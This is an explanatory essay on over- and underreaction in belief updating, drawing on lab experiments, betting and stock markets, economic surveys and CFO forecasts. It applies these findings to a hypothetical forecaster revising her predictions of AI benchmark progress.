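Nora's June surprise had a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of fast AI progress, which matches the strongest evidence in the card experiment. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so a typical participant would read it as:

0.88 × 3.0^0.76 = 2.03

A strength of 2.03 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 7.6. Nora started with a 10% probability of fast progress, so a typical revision, which uses this factor, takes her to 46%, while the correct revision takes her to 69%. The table applies the same curve to other Bayes factors.

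| True Bayes factor | Typical reading | From 50%: correct | From 50%: typical | From 10%: correct | From 10%: typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 52.4% | 53.7% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | 64% | 64% | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 83% | 78% | 36% | 28% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 95% | 88% | 69% | 46% |

Participants in the first experiment always started at 50%, so the 10% columns extrapolate from its results. A second experiment, with 500 new participants, used starting probabilities of a half, a third and a quarter, and showed the same pattern somewhat more strongly, with a β of 0.61. Under those estimates, Nora would end up at 39%. Participants also gave their starting probabilities slightly too little weight when the evidence was strong, which moves a forecaster who starts at 10% a little further up.

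Overreactions to weak evidence can add up, even though each one looks harmless in the table. Suppose Nora hears no dramatic result in June, only twenty minor, independent news items, each with a Bayes factor of 1.16. Together they have the same factor of 20. If she reacted to each one as the curve predicts, she would treat the total as a factor of 64 and end at 88%. This calculation probably exaggerates the danger, because Augenblick and colleagues found, as earlier experiments had, that people react less to several cards than to one card that carries the same total evidence.

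### Basketball games, bets and share options

Problems about card decks resemble a mathematics exam, and people may reason differently about subjects they know. Augenblick and colleagues therefore recruited 500 basketball fans and described moments in a game, such as a team leading by one point with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in a quarter. The researchers told the fans the leading team's chance of winning and whether the next shot went in, then asked for a new estimate. They compared the answers with a calculator based on past games. A basket late in the game says much more about the winner than an early one. The fans knew this, but they gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it. Their β was 0.41, so they were less sensitive to the strength of evidence than the people who judged cards.

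Real markets have no known correct answer, so the researchers used an indirect test. If people update correctly, their average squared revision equals the average fall in variance, a measure of uncertainty. If the average squared revision in a market's implied probabilities is larger than the average fall in variance, traders are overreacting on average, and if it is smaller, they are underreacting.

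The betting data covered about 260,000 games in five sports, from 2006 to 2014. Probabilities moved too much early in the games and too little later. In basketball the change came around the end of the third quarter, as it had among the fans. When a stretch of a game brought no real information, probabilities still moved, on average, about as much as if they had risen three percentage points and then fallen three. As games progressed and more uncertainty disappeared, movement did not keep pace, rising by between 0.81 units in basketball and 0.95 in ice hockey for each extra unit of uncertainty removed.

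Options on the S&P 500 share index, which are in effect bets on its level at a fixed date, behaved similarly. Between 1996 and 2018, the probabilities implied by their prices moved too much until about ten days before that date, and too little or about the right amount afterward. Prices also reflect traders' dislike of risk, but adjusting for that hardly changed the result. The experiments are better evidence about the cause, which market data can't isolate because other errors, such as neglecting one's starting probability, also produce excess movement.

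If AI forecasters behave like these traders, a strong new model in June will move their December forecasts too little and their 2040 forecasts too much, because most news is strong evidence about the near future and weak evidence about the distant one. But a result that reveals a faster underlying pace of progress can be strong evidence about 2040 as well.

### Extreme evidence and reliable evidence

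The card experiments vary only how much support the evidence provides overall. In practice, that support depends on both how striking the evidence looks and how reliable it is, and people treat the two differently. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, summarized studies he conducted with fellow psychologist Dale Griffin, which they published in 1992. They used "strength" for how extreme the evidence is and "weight" for how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is the strength and the credibility of the writer is the weight.

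Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% of the time or 30% of the time. One person sees 4 heads in 5 flips and another sees 32 heads in 60. The strength of the evidence depends only on how many more heads than tails there are. The first person sees 3 more, for a Bayes factor of 12.7 in favor of the 70% coin, and the second sees 4 more, for a Bayes factor of 29.6. Yet people find 4 out of 5 more convincing. In experiments, people were overconfident when a sample was small and lopsided, and underconfident when it was large and only slightly uneven. In another study, people predicted how they and someone they had just met would play cooperation games. They were clearly overconfident about the stranger, whom they judged from a vivid first impression, and slightly underconfident about themselves.

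A forecaster with this habit will overreact to a jump in score on a 15-problem test and underreact to scores modestly above her forecast on a dozen large tests. She would therefore make too much of the LiveCodeBench Pro result on its own and too little of a year of benchmark records that each slightly exceeded her forecast.

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, applied the idea to a problem closer to AI forecasting, telling a lasting change from a fluke. In one of their examples, Xerox moved resources into X-ray chip manufacturing in the late 1980s because Japanese firms had, but the shift never came. In another, from a decade earlier, the bicycle company Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad. Because such cases are easy to find in hindsight, Massey and Wu studied the question in the laboratory.

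Massey and Wu had 40 participants watch balls being drawn from an urn that held mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn that held mostly blue ones. In each of 18 sequences of ten balls, participants gave the probability after every ball that the switch had happened. They knew the chance of a switch, which ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the share of red balls in each urn, which ranged from 60% and 40% to 90% and 10%. Massey and Wu predicted that people would attend to the balls and neglect the system that produced them. They therefore expected relatively more overreaction when switches were rare and the balls were unreliable clues, and relatively more underreaction when switches were common and the clues were clear.

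The fitted model supported the hypothesis. People treated a blue ball with a true Bayes factor of 1.5 as if it were worth 2.1, and one worth 9 as if it were worth 5.6. They treated a 2% chance of a switch as 3.4% and a 20% chance as 10%. The raw revisions support the hypothesis less clearly. After a blue ball, the median participant raised her probability of a switch by 8.4 points when 15.8 was warranted, and people underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings. The gap was widest in the clearest and least stable setting, where they moved 11.6 points instead of 23.1. But as a share of the warranted revision, they did no worse there than in the noisiest and most stable setting, where they moved 2.2 points instead of 5.6. The support therefore comes mostly from the model and from two further experiments that found the same pattern with different tasks.

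Benchmark progress since 2021 looks more like the unstable urn. It has jumped perhaps three or four times in a few years, and the evidence is clear when several laboratories reach similar scores on fresh problems. Forecasters are therefore more likely to underreact than to overreact, and Todd's habit of forecasting halfway between the old trend and the new one fits that pattern.

### Inferring the cause and forecasting the next result

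Nora's two-world calculation is about whether progress is fast or slow, but most AI forecasting questions are about a future score. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) showed in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* that the same people can err in opposite directions on these two kinds of question.

Participants in one experiment learned about an imaginary firm that was either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with random variation around both. After seeing one month's growth, participants gave the probability that the firm was good. In another part of the experiment, they saw the same information and forecast the next month's growth. The two answers should match, because someone who thinks the firm is good with probability 70% should expect growth of 70. But 61% of the answers about the firm were underreactions and 24% were overreactions,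 while 40% of the growth forecasts were underreactions and 54% were overreactions.

Most of the gap arose because people used different shortcuts for the two tasks. When judging the firm, they left their starting probability unchanged in 30% of answers. When forecasting growth, they answered 100 or 0 in 20% of cases, as if certain which kind of firm it was, and repeated the growth figure they had just seen in another 12%. Showing people their own probability that the firm was good while they made the forecast barely reduced the gap, although they could do the calculation when asked to do it on its own.

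Nora's coding forecast after June was 72.4%, a weighted average of her slow and fast scenarios. With the first shortcut, she would forecast 78%, the fast scenario's figure. With the second, she would assume that the next mathematics score will equal the last. A sensible probability of fast progress won't prevent these errors unless she uses it to weight her scenarios.

Other experiments limit how far this result applies to benchmarks. As Augenblick and colleagues note, people overreact less when forecasting a series whose changes last, and often underreact when the changes are almost permanent. The imaginary firm's growth kept returning to a fixed average, so one good month was weak evidence about the next. A benchmark record never falls, so a forecaster who treats a jump as partly temporary will forecast too low.

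### When strong evidence also produces overreaction

How people revise their beliefs also depends on the number of possible explanations. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) asked participants which of several bags a coloured ball came from, and varied the number of bags from 2 to 11. With two equally likely bags, people underreacted as usual. With three, most overreacted at every level of evidence reliability tested, and the overreaction grew with each additional bag.

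Ba and colleagues attribute overreaction to limited attention. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good, with a 70% chance of rising in price, or bad, with a 30% chance. After a rise, the probability that it is good goes from 50% to 70%, but people typically estimate less than 70%. If there are also three types in between, with a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of rising, and all five are equally likely, a rise increases the probability of the best type only from 20% to 28%. People can't hold all five types in mind, so they concentrate on the one that fits the news best and give it too much probability. Noise in their reasoning still pushes them towards underreaction, but with several types the effect of limited attention is stronger.

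Surprise also mattered, even with only two bags. Participants who began with a strong opinion underreacted to evidence that agreed with it and overreacted to evidence that contradicted it. After a miss, AI forecasters face both a surprising result and many possible explanations, such as leaked problems, a single leap or a lasting speed-up. These findings suggest that they might jump to the most dramatic explanation, whereas the card experiments suggest that they would move too little. The second card experiment used up to four decks, but every deck except the green one had the same mix of cards, so participants still had only two kinds of deck to consider.

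*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. The strength of evidence depends on several features, and people attend to only some of them. If they neglect one feature, they show the familiar pattern of overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence. Neglecting several can make them too sensitive to a feature they do notice, so that they overreact to both weak and strong evidence. In a talk on the same work, Bastianello (2025) suggested that inference and forecasting differ because they lead people to picture the problem differently.

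Someone who ignores the number of coin flips might treat every sample as if it had 20. She reads 4 heads in 5 as 16 in 20, a surplus of 12 heads over tails when the real surplus is 3. She reads 9 heads in 10 as 18 in 20, a surplus of 16 when the real one is 8. The second sample is far stronger evidence than the first, and she overreacts to both. A forecaster makes the same mistake by noticing only the size of a jump in score, and not the number of problems or laboratories behind it.

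### Whether feedback improves calibration

People can become better calibrated with practice, but the gains are limited. In experiments published in 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 11 training sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. These gains carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others. A shorter course of three sessions worked about as well and had the same limits.

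In Massey and Wu's urn experiment, participants learned after every sequence whether and when the urn had changed. Their neglect of the system shrank over the first few sequences and then leveled off. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) tested 12 settings and found clear improvement in some and almost none in others, depending partly on how consistent the feedback was. In the first card experiment, the tendency to give stronger evidence less weight had nearly vanished by the twelfth round. In the second, which used more complicated decks, it fell by less than half over 15 rounds.

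AI forecasters get much less feedback than any of these participants. Someone answering an annual survey of ten questions would need 20 years to get as many results as one of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's sessions provided. A good record on one kind of question is also weak evidence of calibration on another, so training on general-knowledge questions may do little for benchmark forecasts. Writing down a reason against one's own answer is quick and doesn't depend on feedback. In experiments with two-choice questions, people who had to do this judged their confidence more accurately, while writing down a reason in favour did not help.

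### What decks and urns leave out

The experiments' instructions tell participants how many spades each deck holds, so they only have to use the numbers correctly. Nora had to guess her numbers, and with a different guess about slow progress, the correct answer would have been 31% and moving to 46% would have been an overreaction. So an observer can't tell from one event whether an expert revised too little. In the betting study, Augenblick and colleagues could only judge the market by averaging over thousands of games.

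Participants in these experiments are also told every possible explanation for what they see, such as every deck a card could have come from. But a forecaster who has just missed badly should consider whether the right explanation is one they hadn't thought of.

The tasks cover only part of the choice between shifting, widening and transferring. Most asked for a single probability or expected value, and none asked for a 90% interval, so they can't show whether people widen their intervals enough after a miss. Each new pair of decks was also unrelated to the last, so no participant had to decide how much a surprise on one question should change her answer to another.

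Experts know their subject and have weeks to think, which could help them revise their beliefs better than paid volunteers do. But knowing basketball did not prevent the fans' errors. Unlike a participant with a deck of cards, an expert who has published a forecast also has a reputation to protect, which gives her a reason to explain away a miss.

Finally, Augenblick and colleagues' result describes an average over many pieces of evidence of the same strength, whereas here everyone reacts to the same public event. If people all notice the same striking feature of an announcement, such as a gold medal, and all overlook the same detail, they may overreact or underreact together, however strong the evidence really is. Taking the median of a panel won't correct this, because it only cancels errors that differ from person to person.

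## Overreaction and underreaction in financial markets and economic forecasts

Nobody knows in advance how far a share price or an inflation forecast should move, whereas an experimenter with two decks of cards knows how far a participant's belief should move. Researchers can still work out afterwards whether people revised too much or too little on average, because if they revised correctly, later changes would not be predictable. Share prices and economic surveys record many thousands of revisions by professionals, and these include both overreactions and underreactions.

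### Drift and reversal

Suppose good news makes a $100 share worth $110. If investors react correctly, the price jumps to $110 and its later changes average zero. If it jumps only to $106 and then rises gradually to $110, investors underreacted, and the later rise is called drift. If it jumps to $114 and then falls back to $110, they overreacted, and the fall is called a reversal. Share prices also move for unrelated reasons, so researchers average over many announcements.

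The best-known price drift follows company earnings announcements. Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas documented it in 1989, and the textbook chapter *Post-earnings announcement drift* reproduces their method. They forecast each firm's quarterly earnings mainly from its earnings in the same quarter a year earlier. They then divided each surprise by the typical size of the firm's past forecast errors and sorted the firms into ten groups. Over the next 60 trading days, shares in the group with the best surprises earned about 4.2% more than shares in the group with the worst. According to EventStudyTools' *Earnings Announcements*, the gap was positive in 41 of 48 quarters from 1974 to 1985, including 11 of the 16 in which the market fell. If the gap were a reward for taking risk, it would not normally be positive so often in falling markets.

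Investors seem to have neglected the link between one quarter's earnings and the next. *A model of investor sentiment* (Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, 1998) reports that, across 2,626 firms, the year-on-year change in a firm's quarterly earnings had a correlation of 0.34 with the change one quarter later, 0.19 two quarters later and 0.06 three quarters later. If earnings were 10 cents a share higher than a year before, the next quarter's were likely to be about 3 cents higher too. Bernard suspected that investors expected no further gain, so the next announcement surprised them in the same direction. In Nora's transfer formula, they acted as if r was 0 when it was about 0.34.

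The drift was larger when investors had more news to follow. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2007), in *Driven to Distraction*, compared days on which few firms reported earnings with days on which many did. On the quietest days, the shares with the best and worst surprises moved apart by 7.07% around the announcement and by another 2.81% over the next 60 trading days. On the busiest days, the figures were 5.67% and 7.41%. News from unrelated industries distracted investors more than news from the same industry. The drift has since shrunk, perhaps because hedge funds now trade on it or because one quarter's earnings have become a weaker guide to the next.

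The classic reversal in share returns takes years to appear. De Bondt and Thaler (1985), in *Does the Stock Market Overreact?*, used New York Stock Exchange data from 1926 to 1982. At the end of each of 16 separate three-year periods, they formed one portfolio of the 35 best-performing shares and another of the 35 worst, then followed both for three more years. The past losers beat the market by 19.6% on average and the past winners trailed it by 5.0%, a gap of 24.6 points. After one year the gap was 5.4 points. When they chose winners and losers on a single year's performance, they found no reversal.

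Sixteen periods is a small sample, and the gap was only 2.2 times its standard error, the typical amount by which an estimate differs from the truth by chance. Most of the losers' gains also came in January, which overreaction doesn't explain. *Measuring Abnormal Performance* (1991) found the effect again after adjusting for company size and market risk, with past losers beating past winners by 5% to 10% a year over five years. The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French argued that past losers are riskier in ways these adjustments miss, so their extra return is a reward for that risk and not the correction of a mistake. Barberis and colleagues cite evidence against this view. Shares in companies for which analysts had forecast the fastest growth tended to fall when those companies next announced their earnings, which suggests that investors had expected too much.

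Barberis and colleagues offer one explanation for both patterns. In their model, a company's earnings changes are unpredictable, but the investor believes earnings alternate between phases in which changes reverse and phases in which they continue. After one good surprise she usually expects a reversal, so she underreacts. After a string of good surprises she decides the company is in a growth phase and pays too much for its stock.

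Someone forecasting AI progress could make the same two mistakes, dismissing the first miss as a blip and then extrapolating too far after the fourth. The second mistake is likely to be smaller for AI, because benchmark scores have a real trend, whereas the model assumes there is none.

### Which kinds of news draw overreaction

Kwon and Tang (2025), in *Extreme Categories and Overreaction to News*, compared 24 kinds of company news, including product launches, lawsuits, mergers and changes of chief executive. They used 197,498 announcements by US companies worth at least $2 billion, from 2011 to 2018.

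They propose that investors judge an announcement by recalling similar ones, and that the ones they recall are outliers. Someone who hears about a new product thinks of the iPhone, not the many forgotten launches. If so, we should expect investors to overreact most to announcements in categories with the most extreme outliers, even when the announcement itself is ordinary.

To measure how extreme a category is, Kwon and Tang took the 10% of its announcements with the largest share price moves on the day. They ranked these moves and fitted a power law, where the chance of exceeding a given size falls as a power of that size. The fit gives one number, ζ (zeta). The move that one announcement in 100 exceeds is 10^ζ times the move that one in ten exceeds. This ratio is 2.0 for ζ = 0.30 and 3.6 for ζ = 0.56.

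Product announcements are a more extreme category of news than earnings announcements, even though they move share prices less on average (1.4% versus 2.6%). A few products matter far more than the rest, while an outstanding earnings report matters only moderately more than a good one.

Kwon and Tang then measured how much of the first day's move continued or reversed over the next 90 trading days. The table gives six of the 24 categories. Positive figures mean drift and negative figures mean reversal.

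| Category | Extremeness (ζ) | One-in-100 move ÷ one-in-ten move | Later change, as a share of the first day's move | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating results | 0.30 | 2.0 | +21% | 24 |
| Earnings | 0.33 | 2.1 | +7% | 4 |
| Product announcements | 0.41 | 2.6 | +3% | 9 |
| Lawsuits | 0.47 | 3.0 | +12% | 15 |
| Change of chief executive | 0.50 | 3.2 | −42% | 19 |
| Merger rumours | 0.56 | 3.6 | −26% | 15 |

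Most of the estimates for individual categories are imprecise, and the result for lawsuits goes against the theory. Across all 24 categories, though, the correlation between extremeness and the later change was −0.65. Kwon and Tang estimate that reversals reach 24% of the first day's move in the most extreme categories, with a 95% interval of 7% to 42%. In the least extreme categories, they estimate drift of up to 6%, with an interval of −2% to 14%. The evidence is therefore stronger for overreaction than for underreaction.

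Extremeness still predicted reversals even with separate controls for rival explanations, such as the average size of the news, the amount of media coverage, how informative the news was and whether the company had scheduled it. The result comes mainly from good news. For bad news, the estimate was less than a third as large, and the true effect could easily be zero.

Investors also disagreed more about news from extreme categories. For a first-day price move of 10%, they traded about 34% more of the company's shares when the news came from the most extreme category than when it came from the least extreme one.

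AI results probably form an extreme category because most new models raise scores by a few points, while a handful, such as Minerva in 2022 and o3 in 2024, changed the outlook. The theory implies that forecasters will read too much into ordinary model releases because each one reminds them of o3. Product announcements, the closest category in the data, give this little support. They were more extreme than days without news, which had a ζ of 0.35, but prices showed no clear drift or reversal after them.

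### Diagnostic expectations

Kwon and Tang were testing a theory called diagnostic expectations, which the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer developed from the psychology of stereotypes. People give too much weight to whatever the news has made more likely, even if it is still unlikely. For each possible outcome:

believed probability ∝ correct probability × (correct probability ÷ reference probability)^θ

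The correct probability accounts properly for the news, and the reference probability is the one that would have applied without it. ∝ means "in proportion to", since the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. θ (theta) sets how strong the bias is, and θ = 0 gives correct beliefs. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, estimated θ at about 0.5 from professional economists' forecasts.

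June's surprise should have raised Nora's probability of fast progress from 10% to 69%, and lowered slow progress from 90% to 31%. With θ = 0.5, the formula gives:

fast progress: 0.69 × (0.69 ÷ 0.10)^0.5 = 1.81

slow progress: 0.31 × (0.31 ÷ 0.90)^0.5 = 0.18

After rescaling, she would believe fast progress is 91% likely, as if the evidence had a Bayes factor of 89 instead of 20. A typical participant in the card experiments would have treated the same evidence as having a Bayes factor of about 7.6, so the two lines of research predict opposite errors in this simple case. Laboratory experiments on problems with several possible explanations fit the theory better, because participants in them also overreacted to strong evidence.

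The formula can also produce underreaction. Kwon and Tang use a day without an announcement as the reference. News from a category with a ζ above 0.35 makes huge outcomes more likely than on such a day, and investors exaggerate the difference. Earnings news, with a ζ of 0.33, makes huge outcomes slightly less likely than on a day without an announcement. Investors exaggerate that difference too, so they underreact.

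### The error-on-revision test

Survey forecasts have no price that could drift or reverse, but each one has a revision and, eventually, an error. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, introduced a test that compares them:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

Researchers collect many pairs of errors and revisions and fit a line that predicts the error from the revision. A forecaster knows her own revision when she makes the new forecast, so if she is using the news correctly, the revision shouldn't help predict her error, and the slope b should be 0. The constant a measures any bias that doesn't depend on the revision, such as the average error of +10 in Nora's earlier mathematics forecasts.

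Suppose that a is 0 and she raises a forecast from 40% to 50%.

- If b = +0.5, the outcome will average 50 + 0.5 × 10 = 55%. She should have raised her forecast by 15 points and raised it by only 10, so she underreacted.
- If b = −0.3, the outcome will average 50 − 0.3 × 10 = 47%. She should have raised it by 7 points, so she overreacted.

In general, the right revision is 1 + b times the one the forecaster made. If she trusts her estimate of b, she could multiply her next revision by 1 + b.

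Careless answers can push b below zero even when people's beliefs are sound. Suppose Nora's last forecast was 40%, and she now believes 50% but writes 55%. The survey records a revision of +15, and an outcome of 50% gives an error of −5. That looks like overreaction, but Nora only wrote down the wrong number. Born, Enders and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Expectations and News*, cite an estimate that such mistakes explain about half of the apparent overreaction among professional forecasters.

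### Why individuals overreact while their average underreacts

Bordalo and colleagues applied the test to two US surveys, each with about 40 professional forecasters at a time. Their 22 series included economic growth, inflation, unemployment, housing starts and interest rates, and some went back to 1968. They found that b was usually negative for individual forecasters, which means overreaction, but usually positive for the consensus (the average of everyone's forecasts), as Coibion and Gorodnichenko had found.

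Individual forecasters can overreact while their average forecast underreacts, because each sees only part of the evidence. Suppose a panel forecasts a benchmark score of 40%, and the true score turns out to be 58%. Before the result, each member has private evidence about the change, such as her own experience with a new model. This evidence equals the true change plus noise, and the noise has twice the variance of the true changes, so she should move her forecast by a third of the change her evidence suggests. If she reacts 50% too strongly, like Bordalo and colleagues' forecasters, she moves it by half. If the noise is independent across a large panel, it mostly averages out, and the average forecast rises by only about 9 points, to 49%.

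| Member | Change her evidence suggests | Correct revision | Her revision | Her new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| B | +18 | +6 | +9 | 49% |
| C | +36 | +12 | +18 | 58% |
| Average | +18 | +6 | +9 | 49% |

The overreaction appears only over many questions, so it can exist even though nobody in the table ended up above 58%. When a member's evidence suggests a change of +18 points, the true change averages +6, because much of what looks like strong evidence is noise. She moves her forecast by 9, so outcomes fall 3 points short of it on average, and b is −3 ÷ 9, or −0.33.

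The panel's average forecast behaves differently because the members' noise cancels out. Their combined evidence suggests a rise of 18 points, which is correct, but no member has seen all of it. The average forecast therefore rises by only 9 points and the outcome is another 9 points higher, so b for the consensus is +1.

Now suppose all the members see the same evidence, such as one published score, and so share the same noise. If the score suggests a change of +18, everyone moves by 9, but the true change averages only 6. Averaging the forecasts doesn't cancel the noise, so the consensus overreacts as much as each member does.

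A reader who sees a crowd median jump after a shock should ask where the members got their evidence. If they had different sources, the median probably hasn't moved far enough. If they all read the same headline, such as news of an Olympiad gold medal, it may have moved too far. Gradual improvement in coding tools is closer to private evidence, because each member notices it in her own work. On forecasting sites that display the crowd's current forecast, members can also learn from one another, which should make the crowd less sluggish than a panel whose members answer in isolation.

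The pattern has exceptions. Individuals underreacted to news about short-term interest rates, and Bordalo and colleagues could not fully explain why. They also cite work on company profits in which analysts underreacted in one-year forecasts, while the consensus forecast of long-run growth overreacted. That fits the laboratory findings on weak and strong evidence. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, 2020) found that forecasts underreact at first to the main shocks behind the business cycle.

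Overreaction was weaker for series in which changes tend to last, as it was in the laboratory, so forecasters will probably overreact less to benchmark records than to most economic news. Tournaments may increase overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues note a theoretical result that forecasters who compete for a single prize put too much weight on their private information, because a forecast near the average is unlikely to win. An entrant in an AI contest may therefore revise her public forecast more than her actual belief.

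### News about one firm and news about the economy

Born and colleagues come closest to testing the choice between specific and general revision. They studied what firms in Italy and Germany expected to happen to their own prices or production, and split the news behind each revision into two kinds:

error = a + b₁ × news about the firm + b₂ × news about the economy

In the Italian survey, firms forecast both their own prices and inflation, so a change in a firm's inflation forecast served as its economy-wide news. In the German survey, the economy-wide news was the difference between a well-known business confidence index and what professional forecasters had expected it to be.

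In both countries b₁ was negative and b₂ was positive, meaning that firms overreacted to news about themselves and underreacted to news about the economy. When the German index was unexpectedly high, a firm's production over the following three months tended to exceed its forecast, according to a summary on VoxEU.

Careless answers could explain a negative b₁, so Born and colleagues also looked at earlier news, because a slip in last quarter's answer can't affect this quarter's error. Older news about a firm still predicted its errors in the same direction. Firms that overreacted more to their own news tended to underreact more to economic news, and they had lower profits.

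Born and colleagues call the cause "island illusion", meaning that firms underestimate how much the wider economy affects them. Suppose a firm's costs fall by 10%, and 6 of those points come from cheaper energy, which lowers its rivals' costs too. If the firm credits most of the fall to its own efficiency, it will expect to undercut its rivals and win many new customers. But the rivals also cut their prices, so the firm sells less than it expected.

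For Nora, a high score on one mathematics benchmark is like news about one firm, and a rise across many benchmarks is like news about the economy. If she makes the same mistake as the firms, she will raise her mathematics forecast too much and underreact to evidence that AI is improving everywhere. After a broad rise, she should check that she has updated every benchmark forecast, including those for tests with no new results.

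The surveys didn't ask firms to forecast one another's results, so they don't show how much a mathematics score should change a coding forecast. They also give the forecaster no reason to change her forecast of business use.

### How far the comparison with AI forecasts holds

Prediction markets cover only a few AI questions, and most of the record comes from surveys and tournaments. A survey forecast contains no reward for risk, so the argument over whether losing stocks' extra returns are a reward for risk doesn't arise. But mistakes in a survey median could last longer than mistakes in a share price, because nobody earns money by correcting them. An investor who notices that a share price has overshot can profit by trading against it, and her trades help to correct it.

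AI forecasting also offers few repetitions. Kwon and Tang had more than 1,000 announcements in every category, while the benchmark surprises so far come from perhaps three or four separate episodes. If the unexplained part of the errors is about as large as the revisions, the standard error of b is roughly 1 ÷ √n, where n is the number of independent episodes. Sixteen episodes would give 0.25 and four would give 0.5, so four episodes could not distinguish a true b of +0.5 from zero. Collecting forecasts from more people would not help much, since they are all responding to the same events.

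Finally, many AI questions take a long time to resolve. Investors corrected most of the overreaction that Kwon and Tang found within 40 trading days. A forecaster who moves her date for human-level AI from 2045 to 2038 may wait a decade or more to learn her error. She can run a version of the test sooner by using her next forecast in place of the outcome:

next forecast − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

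If her revisions are the right size, one shouldn't predict the next. Suppose she goes from 2045 to 2038, then to 2035, then to 2033. Each later revision is in the same direction as the one before and about 40% to 70% as large, which is the pattern drift produces. Three revisions are too few to prove that she is underreacting, for the same reason that four episodes are. The test also detects only mistakes that she later corrects, so it can't detect an error in a forecast she never revises.

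## Experts asked again after events proved them wrong

Researchers sometimes ask the same kind of expert the same question before and after a surprise. The answers show whether the experts moved their central estimate, widened their interval or did neither, and later events can show whether any change helped. The largest such study follows chief financial officers.

### Finance chiefs and the stock market

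Since 2001 a quarterly survey run from Duke University has asked chief financial officers (CFOs) of American companies to forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year. Each gives a best guess, a low figure that the return has a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% interval.

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed more than 13,300 of these CFOs' forecasts. The actual return fell inside the interval 36.3% of the time, and even in the calmest quarters it did so only 59% of the time. The average interval was 14.5 points wide, whereas the middle 80% of past yearly returns covered 42.2 points. When markets became turbulent, CFOs lowered the bottom of their intervals, but not by enough, and the actual return fell outside them more often than usual.

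Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the survey to 2017 and followed individual CFOs from one forecast to the next. The average best guess and the average return were both 5.0%, so the CFOs had no general bias to correct. Their intervals were too narrow, which makes the survey a good test of whether people widen them after a miss.

In 4,643 cases, the researchers had a CFO's forecast, the outcome and the same person's new forecast a year later. The return fell outside the interval about 70% of the time. After a miss, the average CFO widened the interval from 12.3 to 14.3 points, about 7% of the way to the 40.6 points implied by past returns. Only half of those who missed widened their intervals at all. The next intervals of those who did contained the return 29% of the time, compared with 19% for those who did not, and both rates were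 far below the intended 80%.

CFOs whose intervals had contained the return narrowed the next one by 5.6 points on average. Those who had missed widened theirs by 2.0, so the two changes would cancel out if 26% of outcomes were hits. The actual share was 28%, so the average interval hardly changed. A miss must widen intervals by four times as much as a hit narrows them for the hit rate to settle at 80%, and the adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès uses this ratio. Some of the narrowing is regression to the mean, because an unusually wide interval is more likely to contain the outcome and more likely to be followed by a narrower one. Boutros and colleagues still found widening after misses when they accounted for this.

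Boutros and colleagues explain the slow learning with the same mathematics as Nora's fat-tailed forecast, where v is the number of past errors her error bars are based on. An interval of 12.3 points implies a standard deviation of 4.6. A return 17 points from the forecast, a typical distance for this index, is therefore 3.7 standard deviations off. A CFO with v = 35 would widen her interval by 16%, which is what the average CFO did. With v = 4, she would widen it by 88%, to 23 points.

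The CFOs therefore behaved as if about 35 years of results supported their intervals, though 35 years of returns would have supported an initial interval of about 40 points. Their updating was consistent with Bayes' rule, but they started with more confidence than the record justified.

In this model, each new result makes the forecaster more certain of her spread, so she learns less from the next one. Consistent with this, CFOs who missed on their first response widened their intervals by 3.0 points, but by the ninth response a miss had no effect. The CFOs with the narrowest intervals, who most needed to widen them, also widened them least. Those whose first four intervals averaged under 10 points widened by 3% after a later miss, compared with 24% for those whose intervals had averaged over 20 points. The average interval of one CFO who answered 44 times grew from 5 points to 13 over the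 first 17 forecasts and was still about 13 at the end.

CFOs who missed one year and hit the next ended up with intervals 2.4 points wider than at the start, while the intervals of those who hit first and then missed ended up 2.8 points narrower. An early surprise seems to have affected their intervals more than a late one, although this comparison used only 708 cases.

After a return above their interval, the CFOs widened the upper part by 38% and the lower part by 13%. Nora should similarly put her extra tail probability on the side where she missed.

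Ben-David and colleagues also found that CFOs who gave overly narrow ranges for the market did the same for their own companies' projects, which is further evidence for a shared multiplier. They cite a study of 50 years of Japanese surveys in which chief executives had the same fault.

### Wind power costs

Berkeley Lab (2016), a US government laboratory, led a survey of 163 experts on the future cost of wind electricity. The panel needed to correct both its central estimate and its interval. CleanTechnica's *Wind Energy Costs Set To Continue To Decline, According To Berkeley Lab* (2016) reported that in late 2015 the typical expert expected costs to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030 and by 35% to 41% by 2050. The experts also gave a low-cost case, with only a 10% chance that costs would be lower still, and a matching high-cost case.

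From 2014 to 2019, wind energy costs fell by roughly as much as experts had predicted they would by 2030. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* that costs fell 28% to 36% on land and 28% to 49% at sea. Both declines were larger than in the typical expert's low-cost case.

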